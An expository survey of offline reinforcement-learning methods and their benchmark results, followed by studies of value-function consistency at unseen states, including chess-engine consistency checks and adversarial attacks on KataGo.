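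Matching the log too closely is a problem if the logged policy was poor. BEAR, introduced in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, only requires the policy to stay among actions that the data contain, not to choose them as often as the logged policy did. At the fork, a policy that always takes the middle meets this requirement even though the logged policy takes it 20% of the time. However, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Frictional Q-Learning*, note that the known bound on extrapolation error for methods of this sort grows as 1/(1 − γ)². The factor is 100 at a discount of 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99, so over long horizons even a small mismatch with the data makes the bound too loose to guarantee much.

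TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Shixiang Gu introduced in 2021, dispenses with the generative model. Its actor μ minimises

−α Q̄(s, μ(s)) + ‖μ(s) − a‖² / n

averaged over logged states and actions, where Q̄ is the critic's value divided by its typical size and n is the number of action dimensions. Suppose there is one dimension and Q̄ rises with a constant slope of 1. The actor then moves α/2 away from the logged action and stops, however far the slope continues. The critic's targets use the actor's own choices, so the critic aims at the ordinary Bellman equation for the learned policy, and the caution is all in the policy.

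*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) proves that when the log contains different actions in similar states, this penalty pulls the actor toward their average. If half the drivers in a log steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, the average is to drive straight at it. That average is inside the convex hull of the logged actions, so the critic may estimate its value reasonably well and push the actor away from it, but the penalty pushes the actor back. More recent methods therefore represent the logged actions with diffusion or flow models, which can preserve both groups of actions.

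A successor called ReBRAC puts a similar penalty into the critic as well. Its target, as Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026), in *ReBRAC-v2*, write it, is

r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − α_Q F(a′, â′) ]

where a′ is the policy's next action, â′ is the logged one and F measures the distance between them. The critic then satisfies the Bellman equation for a reward that includes a charge for leaving the data. Tarasov and Katzschmann removed this term from their own version because it had made little difference in ReBRAC's original tests.

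### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the values much more. In its simplest form it minimises

½ (TD error)² + α [ average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the logged actions ]

The term added to the training loss lowers the values of actions the policy is likely to choose and raises the values of actions in the dataset. A common version replaces the average value of the policy's actions with a soft maximum over all actions.

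For a table, we can find the result by setting the derivative with respect to each entry to zero. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy chooses a, and β(a|s) the share of the log that chose it. Then

Q(s, a) = r + γ E[ V(s′) ] − α [ π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1 ]

The value function in conservative Q-learning (CQL) satisfies the Bellman equation for the learned policy, but with a different reward. An action's reward is lower than its true reward if the policy chooses it more often than it was chosen in the logged data, and higher if the policy chooses it less often. CQL therefore violates the original equation by design, even for actions with plenty of data.

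Suppose the policy at the fork always takes the middle and α is 0.02. The policy chooses the middle five times as often as the log did, so the middle's value falls by 0.02 × 4 to 1.12. The value of left rises by 0.02 to 1.02. The policy still prefers the middle, but its value at the start is 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008 instead of 1.08. The log contains no right turns, so no target holds the estimate for right at 1.5, and the penalty keeps lowering that estimate for as long as the policy chooses right.

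The penalty averages zero over the logged actions (0.8 × −1 + 0.2 × 4 = 0) and is never negative on average over the policy's own actions. The policy's estimated value is therefore too low, apart from errors caused by limited data. This is intended, because it keeps the agent from departing from the logged behavior on the basis of an overestimate.

However, a large α also discourages good actions that are merely rare in the log. With α = 0.1, the policy cannot settle on always taking the middle, because that would lower the middle's estimated value to 0.8 and raise the left's to 1.1. It settles on taking the middle 52% of the time, where both estimates are 1.04. It then earns about 1.10 on average, although the middle earns 1.2 and appears 20 times in the log.

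A milder kind of pessimism changes the action used in the target and leaves the reward alone. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) train two Q-networks and subtract half the gap between their estimates from the average. Estimates of 1.5 and 0.5 give 0.5, and estimates of 1.25 and 1.15 give 1.15. The method then moves the policy's action a short way in the direction that raises this pessimistic estimate fastest, and uses the new action in the target. The critic is therefore trained to satisfy the Bellman equation for this auxiliary policy. They report that this improves both TD3+BC and a diffusion-based method. Disagreement between the two networks is only a rough sign of error, since both learn from the same data and may make the same mistake.

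### Learning only from logged actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), by Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine, never evaluates an unseen action during training. It learns a state value V from the logged actions by expectile regression, the asymmetric loss that Transitive RL also uses, minimising

w(u) × u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The weight w is τ when u is positive and 1 − τ when u is negative. The minimiser is called an expectile. The Q-function is then trained by ordinary regression on the target r + γV(s′).

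With τ = 0.5, V is the plain average over the logged actions. At the fork, this is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.04. With τ = 0.9 it is 1.14, and with τ = 0.99 it is 1.19. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 1.2, the value of the best logged action. The network's estimate for turning right doesn't affect V at any τ. Random outcomes don't inflate V, because Q first averages over the next states and the asymmetry applies only to the choice between actions.

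The learned function satisfies a Bellman equation in which an expectile over the logged actions replaces the maximum, and the training enforces it only where there are data. Values elsewhere can be anything. This does no harm to the targets, but the agent still needs a policy, and taking the action with the highest Q would bring the unseen actions back. IQL therefore trains its policy by imitation, giving each logged action the weight

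exp( h [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ] )

With h = 10, the middle gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of left at the fork, and the policy takes it about 65% of the time.

Weighted imitation cannot find a good action that lies between two groups of logged ones, as the 2025 paper on infeasible actions points out. The paper also tested IQL with its two techniques, reward scaling with layer normalisation and a penalty on infeasible actions. On a very large maze, reward scaling with layer normalisation raised IQL's score from 13.3 to 36.6, and adding the penalty raised it only to 37.3. The small gain from the penalty fits the explanation of what it does, since IQL's targets never depend on actions outside the data.

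### A single improvement step

An agent can also avoid evaluating its own policy. One-step methods first learn the Q-function of the policy that gathered the data, using the SARSA update with the logged next actions. They then improve the policy once, keeping it close to the data. The learned Q-function satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for the policy that gathered the data, and every action in that equation appears in the data.

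At the fork, a one-step method values left at 1 and the middle at 1.2, so the improved policy takes the middle. But the method still values the fork itself at 1.04, the average under the logged behaviour. Suppose the start also had a logged exit paying 1. The method would compare 1 with 0.9 × 1.04 = 0.936 and choose the exit, although continuing and then taking the middle is worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. The method cannot combine improvements at several points along the way because it values each action as if the agent will return to the logged behaviour afterwards.

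Even so, David Brandfonbrener and colleagues found in 2021 that, on a large part of D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, this approach beat the published scores of methods that improve the policy repeatedly. On those datasets, avoiding bad targets apparently helped more than planning several improvements ahead. The improvement step still needs its restriction, because the critics whose highest-valued actions lay near the edge of the robot's range had also learned from logged actions alone.

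The next table shows how these methods treat the fork. The right-hand column gives the average reward their policies would earn there.

| Method | Equation that the learned values satisfy | Learned value of the fork | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Q-learning | Optimality equation, including the guess for right | 1.5 | 0 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | Optimality equation over logged actions | 1.2 | 1.2 |
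| CQL, α = 0.02 | The learned policy's equation, with an altered reward | 1.12 | 1.2 |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | The learned policy's equation, with an altered reward | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| IQL, τ = 0.9 and h = 10 | Expectile equation over logged actions | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| One-step | The logged policy's equation | 1.04 | 1.2 |

CQL with the larger penalty gives the same value as the one-step method. Choi and colleagues mention a 2023 result that the two approaches can coincide under specific assumptions.

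D4RL scores run from roughly 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. AntMaze tasks use a four-legged robot in mazes, Adroit tasks use a robotic hand, and locomotion tasks use three simulated robots, including Hopper. The 2025 paper on infeasible actions gives the following averages.

| Method | AntMaze | Adroit | Locomotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 20.5 | 64.7 | 58.2 |
| CQL | 40.8 | 54.0 | 60.8 |
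| IQL | 50.7 | 69.3 | 59.9 |
| ReBRAC | 60.6 | 75.0 | 71.0 |
| PARS | 81.6 | 79.9 | 77.3 |

TD3+BC, CQL and IQL are within three points of one another on locomotion. They differ most in the mazes, where the agent has to join pieces of different logged routes. TD3+BC scored 0.2 and 0.0 on the two large mazes, while IQL scored 39.6 and 47.5. PARS is built on TD3+BC, so its lead suggests TD3+BC's weakness was largely in its critic. The numbers come from the paper that proposed PARS, which took most of the other methods' scores from their original publications, so the amount of tuning varies.

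### Several small steps

The "step" in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* is a single update of the actor away from a reference point, so the paper is not about one-step methods in the earlier sense. TD3+BC takes one such step from the data, of size T = α/2. Choi and colleagues replace it with a chain of K actors, each with a step size of T/K. The first actor stays near the data, and each later one stays near the actor before it. The agent uses only the last actor.

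A chain of steps can reach actions that no single step can. Suppose an action has two coordinates and starts at (1, 1), and the critic's value at (x, y) is ½(x² + 2y²) below its maximum at (0, 0). One step of size h leads to (1/(1 + h), 1/(1 + 2h)), so two steps of size 1 lead to (1/4, 1/9). A single step must have size 3 to reach 1/4 in the first coordinate, and that gives 1/7 in the second instead of 1/9.

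They tested chains on nine D4RL locomotion tasks with values of T from 0.05 to 40.

| Total step size T | TD3+BC, average score | Chain of four, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

With small steps, the chain and TD3+BC score about the same. With larger steps, TD3+BC collapses early, scoring below 20 in 54% of the combinations of task and step size T above 1.5, compared with 25% for the chain. The chain is therefore less sensitive to step size, but its advantage over a well-tuned TD3+BC is much smaller. With T chosen on two of the three robots and tested on the third, the chain averaged 78.4 and TD3+BC 74.8, and the chain was worse on one of the robots. The boundaries between the three ranges of T were drawn after the results were seen.

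The critic's targets come from the first actor in the chain, which stays closer to the data than TD3+BC's actor does at the same T. The critic is therefore trained on the Bellman equation of a cautious policy, while the agent acts with a bolder one. In a shared test, replacing the logged next action with the first actor's action changed the target values, at the median, by 38% less than replacing it with TD3+BC's action. This may explain much of the gain. In the middle range, the last actor outscored the first by about nine points, but the 95% interval is −5.4 to 23.6.

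In a control experiment, Choi and colleagues kept four actors but tied the last three to the first instead of each to its predecessor. The average score was 0.7 points higher than with the moving reference, which casts doubt on the idea that moving the reference point matters in itself. On individual tasks, the effect of the moving reference ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 33.

With IQL's critic, extra steps helped on some mixed data but ruined policies trained on expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah. An expert's actions leave little room for improvement, so moving further from them probably adds mostly risk. Whether extra steps help therefore depends on the data, and a user can't determine a safe step size from the chain's depth alone.

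### Where the methods stand on OGBench

D4RL's locomotion tasks no longer separate the methods well. Newer work uses *OGBench*, a benchmark with 8 types of environment and 85 datasets, including long mazes, puzzles and robot arms that move cubes. It was built for agents that must reach given goals, but most comparisons use versions with one fixed task each. Tarasov and Katzschmann compared methods on 50 of these versions in August 2026, scoring them by average success rate in percent.

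| Method | How it limits unseen actions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC-v2 | Policy pulled toward logged actions in three ways | 74.8 |
| DriftQL | Generated actions attracted to logged ones | 52.3 |
| GFP | Flow model of the data, guided by the critic | 52.1 |
| FAC | Flow model, plus a critic penalty on unlikely actions | 50.2 |
| FQL | Flow model condensed into a one-pass actor | 43.6 |
| ReBRAC | Penalties on both actor and critic | 31.0 |
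| IQL | Only logged actions in the targets | 23.4 |
| Imitation | No values at all | 2.8 |

ReBRAC-v2 is a descendant of TD3+BC. Its critic target is simply the reward plus the discounted average of four networks' values for the policy's next action, and only the policy is constrained. The actor is an invertible network that can compute the exact probability of any action. Its loss falls as the logged action becomes more probable and rises with the squared and absolute distance from that action. Removing the two distance penalties lowered the average score on six development tasks from 63.7 to 7.4, and retuning raised it only to 18.7. The penalties that keep the policy close to the data thus mattered more than any critic refinement that was removed.

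Part of ReBRAC-v2's lead comes from search when the agent acts. It samples 32 actions, improves each with the critic's gradient and takes the best. The same search added at most three points to the main competing methods, so it cannot account for the whole lead.

A more serious complication is that the tuning was not offline, although the updates were. Tarasov and Katzschmann chose the design after about 600 trial runs on six of the tasks, then chose two coefficients per environment from 16 combinations. Both choices used the returns of policies run in the simulator, so a hospital with only records could not tune the method this way. On the 40 tasks not used for any selection, ReBRAC-v2 still averaged 74.1, against 54.2 for DriftQL. On the 185 remaining tasks in the original suite, ReBRAC-v2 averaged only 40.6.

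The method also fails on one environment, Cube Double, where a robot arm moves two cubes. It scored 8.3 there, compared with 40.1 for GFP. Removing some of the critic's regularisation improved its results on Cube Double but hurt them in the ant mazes, and Tarasov and Katzschmann have no conclusive explanation.

Later methods score much higher on Cube Double. *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends DriftQL, which pulls generated actions toward the logged one and pushes them apart from each other. The new method, VRQL, makes actions with low estimated values push harder, so the others move toward better regions. VRQL scored 58, and *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) reports about 65. *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) reports 97, 82, 93 and 25 on the first four of the five tasks, although it uses the best checkpoint of each run, which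 inflates the scores.

VRQL's ten category scores average 65.6, below ReBRAC-v2's 74.8, under a slightly different protocol that averages three late checkpoints. Most of the difference comes from the large humanoid maze, where VRQL scored 8 and ReBRAC-v2 72.2, and the 3×3 button puzzle, where they scored 54 and 99.6. IQL's expectile method of training a critic has fallen behind as well. In *Generative Value Classifier*'s comparison, a method that pairs an expectile critic with a modern flow policy trailed on six of seven types of task, so a better policy alone does not close the gap.

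### When the agent can act again

When an offline agent starts training online, it often gets worse before new experience corrects its extrapolation error. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) pre-trained agents with CQL-type methods, IQL and TD3+BC, then continued training with an ordinary online algorithm. Performance often fell immediately, as the agents moved into states and actions that their critics had never learned about. Larger datasets did not prevent this, and online training quickly undid what the agents had learned even when the data were sufficient for learning an optimal policy.

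Altered Bellman equations cannot fully explain why agents lose performance during online training. Online training with the plain target has to undo CQL's penalty, but TD3+BC agents lost performance too, and their critic has no such penalty. De Lara and Shkurti took the network weights before and after online training and measured the reward at points on the line between them. The reward dipped between the two ends when agents had lost performance and rose steadily when they hadn't. This is suggestive evidence, since training need not follow a straight line.

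Their remedy trains the critic so that its slope with respect to the action matches the direction in which logged actions become more likely:

∇ₐ Q(s, a) ≈ α(s) × ∇ₐ log p(a|s)

Here p(a|s) is the probability of the action in the data, estimated with a diffusion model that favours successful episodes, and α(s) is a learned scale. Values then fall as actions move away from the data in any direction. Agents trained this way moved to online training without a drop in performance on any of the six tasks. On four of them, the total reward lost during online training was 34 to 58% lower than with the best alternative.

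Online training also improves PARS. After 300,000 steps, its average AntMaze score rose from 81.6 to 95.2, while RLPD, which learns online from scratch with access to the offline data, reached 78.4. Removing the penalty on impossible actions at the start of online training made learning unstable. The penalty was apparently still needed to keep the critic's values sloping downward at the edge of the data while the agent collected the experience that would make it unnecessary.

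## How consistent trained value functions are on unseen states

The offline agents often got worse at first when they moved to online training, because they reached states and actions their critics had not been trained on. Every trained value function has to estimate values at such states, since a network trains on a tiny share of the possible positions in a game or poses of a robot. Its estimates at neighbouring unseen states may contradict one another, or they may agree and still be wrong.

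The three-state chain showed both failures. A value of 0.5 at s2 contradicts its neighbours, which can be detected by comparing the network's outputs on the three states. The values 1.62, 1.8 and 2 are consistent with one another but twice what they should be, and only the reward on leaving s3 shows this. In a long game, the outcome that exposes such an error may be a hundred moves away.

### A Bellman check on a chess engine

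*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays far better than any human. Nobody knows the correct evaluation of a difficult middlegame position, so the paper looks for pairs of evaluations that cannot both be right. Leela scores a position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win) for the player to move. It combines a neural network with a tree search, and the number of search nodes sets how many positions it examines before answering.

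One of their tests is a Bellman check. Chess has no discount, no reward before the end and no chance in its moves. The value of a position is therefore the value after the best move, with the sign reversed because the turn has passed to the opponent:

V(s) = max over moves of [ −V(s′) ]

Fluri et al. had the chess engine Leela evaluate a position and recommend a move, then played the move and had Leela evaluate the new position. If the score is 0.3 before the move, it should be −0.3 after it, because the second score is from the opponent's side. A score of −0.1 leaves a gap of 0.2, which is the Bellman error with Leela's recommended move in place of the maximum over all moves.

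Some gap is legitimate, because Leela's scores are expectations and each move removes a little uncertainty about the result. Fluri and colleagues estimate this unavoidable gap at around 1/N, where N is the number of single turns left, or about 0.02 with 50 turns to go. They tested Leela on 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Leela learned by playing against itself, so it had probably seen few of these exact positions, but the test is mild because they are ordinary chess positions. The table gives the share of positions where the evaluation shifted by more than each amount.

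| Search nodes | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

At 400 nodes, 0.03% is about 120 positions. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, that estimate was 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. A contradiction alone does not show which evaluation is wrong, but here the checkmate shows that the first one was.

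Positions with a single legal move give a cleaner test, because the maximum has only one entry and the choice of move cannot cause an inconsistency. At 400 nodes, the evaluation shifted by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of these cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.01%.

Another test uses symmetry instead of the Bellman equation. Without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change a position's value. Fluri et al. generated 200,000 random eight-piece positions of this kind and measured the largest difference in evaluation across seven transformations. The difference exceeded 0.05 in 20.2% of positions and 0.5 in 0.09%.

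Random sampling misses most of the worst cases. At 1,600 nodes, a genetic algorithm that bred new positions from the most inconsistent ones found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% for random sampling. Its advantage was limited to these extreme cases, and random sampling found more positions with differences above 0.05 (15.0%, compared with 8.9%). A low average rate of contradiction is therefore weak evidence of what an opponent who looks for bad positions could find.

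All of these tests can detect contradictions and nothing else. An engine that scored every position 0 would pass every one of them.

Fluri and his co-authors also tested whether improving one kind of consistency in GPT-4's forecasts improves others. When they prompted the model to consider a question together with its opposite, strong contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases. But strong contradictions between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and strong violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. They call this only a small piece of evidence, and prompting is a weak substitute for training.

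### What search at run time repairs

Leela does not search with one node, so the first row of the table shows how consistent training alone made the network's outputs. Search, a form of decision-time planning, then bases each evaluation partly on later positions. Going from one node to 3,200 cut the number of shifts above 0.05 about eightfold and those above 0.25 more than 350-fold, so large contradictions are easier to remove. Progress slows as the node budget grows. Using eight times as many nodes, from 400 to 3,200, reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

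The chess engine Stockfish allows a second comparison because it can evaluate positions with either a neural network or hand-written rules. The hand-written version needs far more search to play as well as Leela at 400 nodes. With that much search, its evaluation shifted by more than 0.5 after a recommended move in 0.2% of positions, compared with 1.1% for the neural version. When Fluri and his co-authors cut the hand-written version's search to the neural version's budget, its rate rose to 1.2%. They take this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation.

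Search can correct an estimate only if it reaches positions where the network is right. Go shows what happens when it does not.

### Values that agree on a win until the loss

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. One output of KataGo's network proposes moves, and another estimates the chance of winning. The win estimate is trained on the final results of games KataGo plays against itself, which are Monte Carlo targets, so bootstrapping did not cause the errors that follow.

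The attacking program trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights, and its training took about 14% of the computation that KataGo's had. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where visits measure the amount of search. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures.

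For most of such a game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99%, and then it collapses, often just one move before the capture. Suppose the estimate stays at 0.99 for 100 moves and drops to 0 when the group is captured. The Bellman equation holds on every move except the last, but all 100 estimates are 0.99 too high. A check like the one on Leela, applied to a random position from this game, would almost always pass. In some games the estimate swung back and forth before it settled, which made the contradictions visible.

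KataGo's value estimates predict the result when both players are KataGo, and a copy that misses the danger to its own ring may also miss the chance to capture an opponent's. In that case the values would be coherent and accurate for self-play, and wrong only against a player who knows how to capture such rings.

More search helped KataGo, but slowly. The attacker still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. This is probably because search combines the network's estimates for the positions it reaches. If those estimates are all near 0.99, the result is also near 0.99 until the search reaches the capture.

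One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. KataGo therefore misjudged a whole class of positions, which is more serious than misjudging a few unusual sequences of moves.

### Attempts to train the weakness away

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions taken from the attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker then almost never won. After further training against the new networks, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

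Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later networks from the same training run and tried two defences of their own. The first alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new KataGo. The second was a Go program trained from scratch with a vision transformer, to see whether the vulnerability came from the usual convolutional network, which processes the board starting from small neighbourhoods.

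| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
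| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Eight times as much search nearly eliminated the newly trained attacker's wins, but other versions of the ring attack still worked at 65,536 visits.

After the nine rounds, KataGo beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, but it lost to new attackers that made rings of a different size or put different stones inside them. To a human player these differences are slight, and the new rings are no harder to defend against, but the corrections to the network's values did not carry over from one kind of ring to the next. The newly trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat.

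The transformer also failed, so convolution cannot be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only opponents of equal strength is unlikely to explore such positions, which leaves them poorly covered in training. They also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. Finding the attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computation as the defence. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, so later ones may be more or less vulnerable.

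### Why TD training can weaken generalisation

KataGo learned its values from real game outcomes, yet they failed to carry over between similar positions. Bootstrapping can add another problem. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that TD learning teaches a network to treat similar states separately. Their explanation begins with a table of values.

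Suppose every entry gets small, equal updates, and split the error in the table into patterns. With TD, the size of a pattern after training time t is proportional to

exp( −t (1 − γλ) )

λ is the ratio of the average error at the next states to the error at the current state. It is 1 if the error is the same everywhere and −1 if it flips sign at every step. With a discount of 0.99, the shared error shrinks as exp(−0.01t) and the alternating error as exp(−1.99t). When the alternating error has shrunk to 1% of its starting size, 98% of the shared error is still there. Monte Carlo learning shrinks both at the same rate and would have about 10% of each left at that point. The rates 0.01 and 1.99 equal the Bellman errors that shared and alternating errors of 1 produce.

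TD learns the differences in value between neighbouring states early and the overall level of the values late. A network usually generalises best from smooth patterns, which TD supplies last. Lyle and her co-authors argue that fitting the jagged patterns first pushes a network toward storing each state's value separately.

One test updates a network on one state at a time and records how much its outputs at other states change. The results are summarised in a number called the update rank, which is high if each update affects only its own state, as in a table, and low if every update changes the outputs at all states together. Deep Q-networks playing Atari games with frequent rewards ended up with a higher update rank than untrained networks, but the rank stayed low where there was no reward to learn from. In a set of games with randomly generated levels, a critic that learned only from TD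 also had a higher rank than the networks that learned policies, at least early in training.

Weak generalisation makes divergence less likely, but the cost falls on states the agent has not visited.

Lyle and her colleagues propose distillation as a remedy. After TD training ends, a fresh network learns to copy the old network's final outputs by ordinary regression, so it never fits the jagged early targets. On four Atari games, networks that copied the Q-values were more likely than the originals to choose the same action after random noise changed the screen. Networks that copied only the chosen actions did even better.

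The evidence for new environments is less direct. On randomly generated levels outside the training set, distilled networks scored clearly higher than the originals in several games. However, these networks copied PPO policies, not value functions. Lyle and colleagues measured generalisation and choice of action, so their results do not show whether distilled values at unseen states are accurate or agree with one another. A copy also gets no new information about rewards, so it repeats any error the original makes on the states used for copying.

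### Taking over from another agent

One can examine values in unfamiliar states directly by putting an agent there and letting it continue. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained 160 agents with several algorithms on four simulated robots. They then started each agent from the middle of runs by other successful agents, which they call strangers. These states were recoverable, because the stranger had kept the robot upright from that point.

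On Humanoid, the most complicated robot, agents trained with the SAC algorithm fell in 38.0% of the states they took over from other SAC agents, compared with 0.9% for the agents that had produced those states. For PPO, the figures were 81.6% and 3.9%. Agents trained by the same algorithm balance in different postures, so their states barely overlap. On the four-legged Ant, which is hard to knock over, SAC agents failed 2.7% of the time.

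Lan and his co-authors also recorded the agent's Q-value for its own chosen action at the moment of takeover. The table shows the averages for SAC agents taking over from other SAC agents.

| Robot | On its own states | On strangers' states where it then succeeded | On strangers' states where it then fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 590 | 305 | 103 |
| Hopper | 363 | 355 | 337 |

On Humanoid, the value function's estimates were much lower in states where the agent was about to fall, so they were somewhat useful for predicting falls. But the estimates varied widely, with standard deviations of 136 for failures and 182 for successes. On Hopper, the average Q-values for failures and successes were so close that the Q-value was almost useless for predicting failure.

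After the successful takeovers, the value estimates appear to be too low. The agents did about as well as the strangers from those states, yet the agents' Humanoid estimates there were about half those on their own states. In offline learning, by contrast, extrapolation error does harm by making values too high. The Humanoid estimates must also be inconsistent with each other, unless the agent loses a lot of reward while recovering. An agent that recovers its usual posture returns to states it values at around 590, so its estimates must rise along the way by more than the Bellman equation allows. The study did not compare successive estimates, so it can detect wrong values but does not measure how they disagree with each other.

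A low Q-value is a reliable enough warning of failure to be useful in training. In self-trajectory augmentation, which Lan and colleagues propose, the agent sometimes restarts from a state it visited earlier in training. It draws five promising candidates and picks the one with the lowest current Q-value. This lowered the Humanoid failure rate on other SAC agents' states from 38.0% to 5.8%, while picking a candidate at random lowered it only to 19.7%. The method needs a simulator that can return to a stored state.

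### Disagreement as a warning

Contradictions can be useful too, because they mark states where a value function has not settled. An agent with a learned model of its environment can estimate a state's value directly, or run the model forward one or more steps and use the value function there. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, use the disagreement between these estimates to measure the agent's uncertainty. At a familiar state the estimates might be 0.81, 0.81 and 0.80, and at an unfamiliar one 0.81, 0.6 and 0.3. They report that the signal helps with exploration, with acting safely when conditions change and with planning. It requires no networks beyond the model and value function the agent already has. In most of the lost Go games, however, the estimates would probably all have been 0.99, so this method would not have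 detected any uncertainty.

In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) trained agents to drive through a simulated roundabout where the other traffic was either all cars or all bicycles. They then tested the agents in mixed traffic, a new combination of familiar vehicles. The Q-values that CQL had learned were about as high in mixed traffic as in the training traffic, and they conclude that the network shows signs of memorising. They compared the estimates with the rewards the agent then collected, in both failed and successful runs, so their test can detect estimates that agree with one another but are wrong.

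CQL's penalty does not help here, because it applies only at logged states and the log contains no mixed traffic. More exploration would not help either, because the training environment never produces mixed traffic.

Duan and his co-authors avoid the problem by not learning values. They trained a diffusion model to imitate successful runs, with the type of each nearby vehicle as an extra input, and it had roughly half as many crashes in mixed traffic. The comparison shows that some networks can combine familiar elements, but it doesn't fix the value function. The value measurement also covers only one algorithm in one driving task.

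### Values or policies

Errors in the values at unseen states may not be the main limit on performance. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) trained the value function first and then extracted a policy from it, varying the amount of data for each stage to separate their effects. They tested several value-learning methods and three ways of extracting a policy in eight environments.

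The policy extraction method often mattered more than the value learning method. On a simulated walker with varied exploratory data, policies extracted from an IQL value function scored 99 with weighted imitation and 191 when they followed the critic's gradient while staying near the data. With SARSA in place of IQL, the scores were 94 and 193. The main exception was a large ant maze with sparse rewards and long routes, where policies extracted from SARSA's values scored 0 under every extraction method and those extracted from IQL's scored 12 to 24.

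The other bottleneck was how the policy behaved in new states. Park and his co-authors continued training offline agents online in six tasks and compared the agents' actions with those of an expert. In many of the tasks, the error fell on states that the agent itself visited but stayed flat on states from the original dataset. The error on visited states also predicted performance best. They conclude that current methods may already learn nearly the best policy for the states in their data. The experiment measured errors in actions, so it does not show whether the values at the new states were consistent or accurate.

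One of their experiments gives indirect evidence about the values. They froze the trained Q-function and, while the agent was acting, moved each of its actions a little in the direction that raised the Q-value:

a ← a + β ∇ₐ Q(s, a)

Here β sets the size of the move. Moving the action this way improved performance in many of the tasks, so the critic must have had useful information about which nearby actions were better, even in states where the policy had gone wrong. That requires much less than correct values, because adding the same amount to the value of every action in a state leaves the slope unchanged. A critic could therefore fail every Bellman check at an unseen state and still have a slope that leads the agent to better actions.

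Performance also generally improved when Park and colleagues added more noise to the expert that gathered the data, even though the recorded actions were worse. The noisier expert visited more states, so fewer of the states the agent later reached were missing from its training data.
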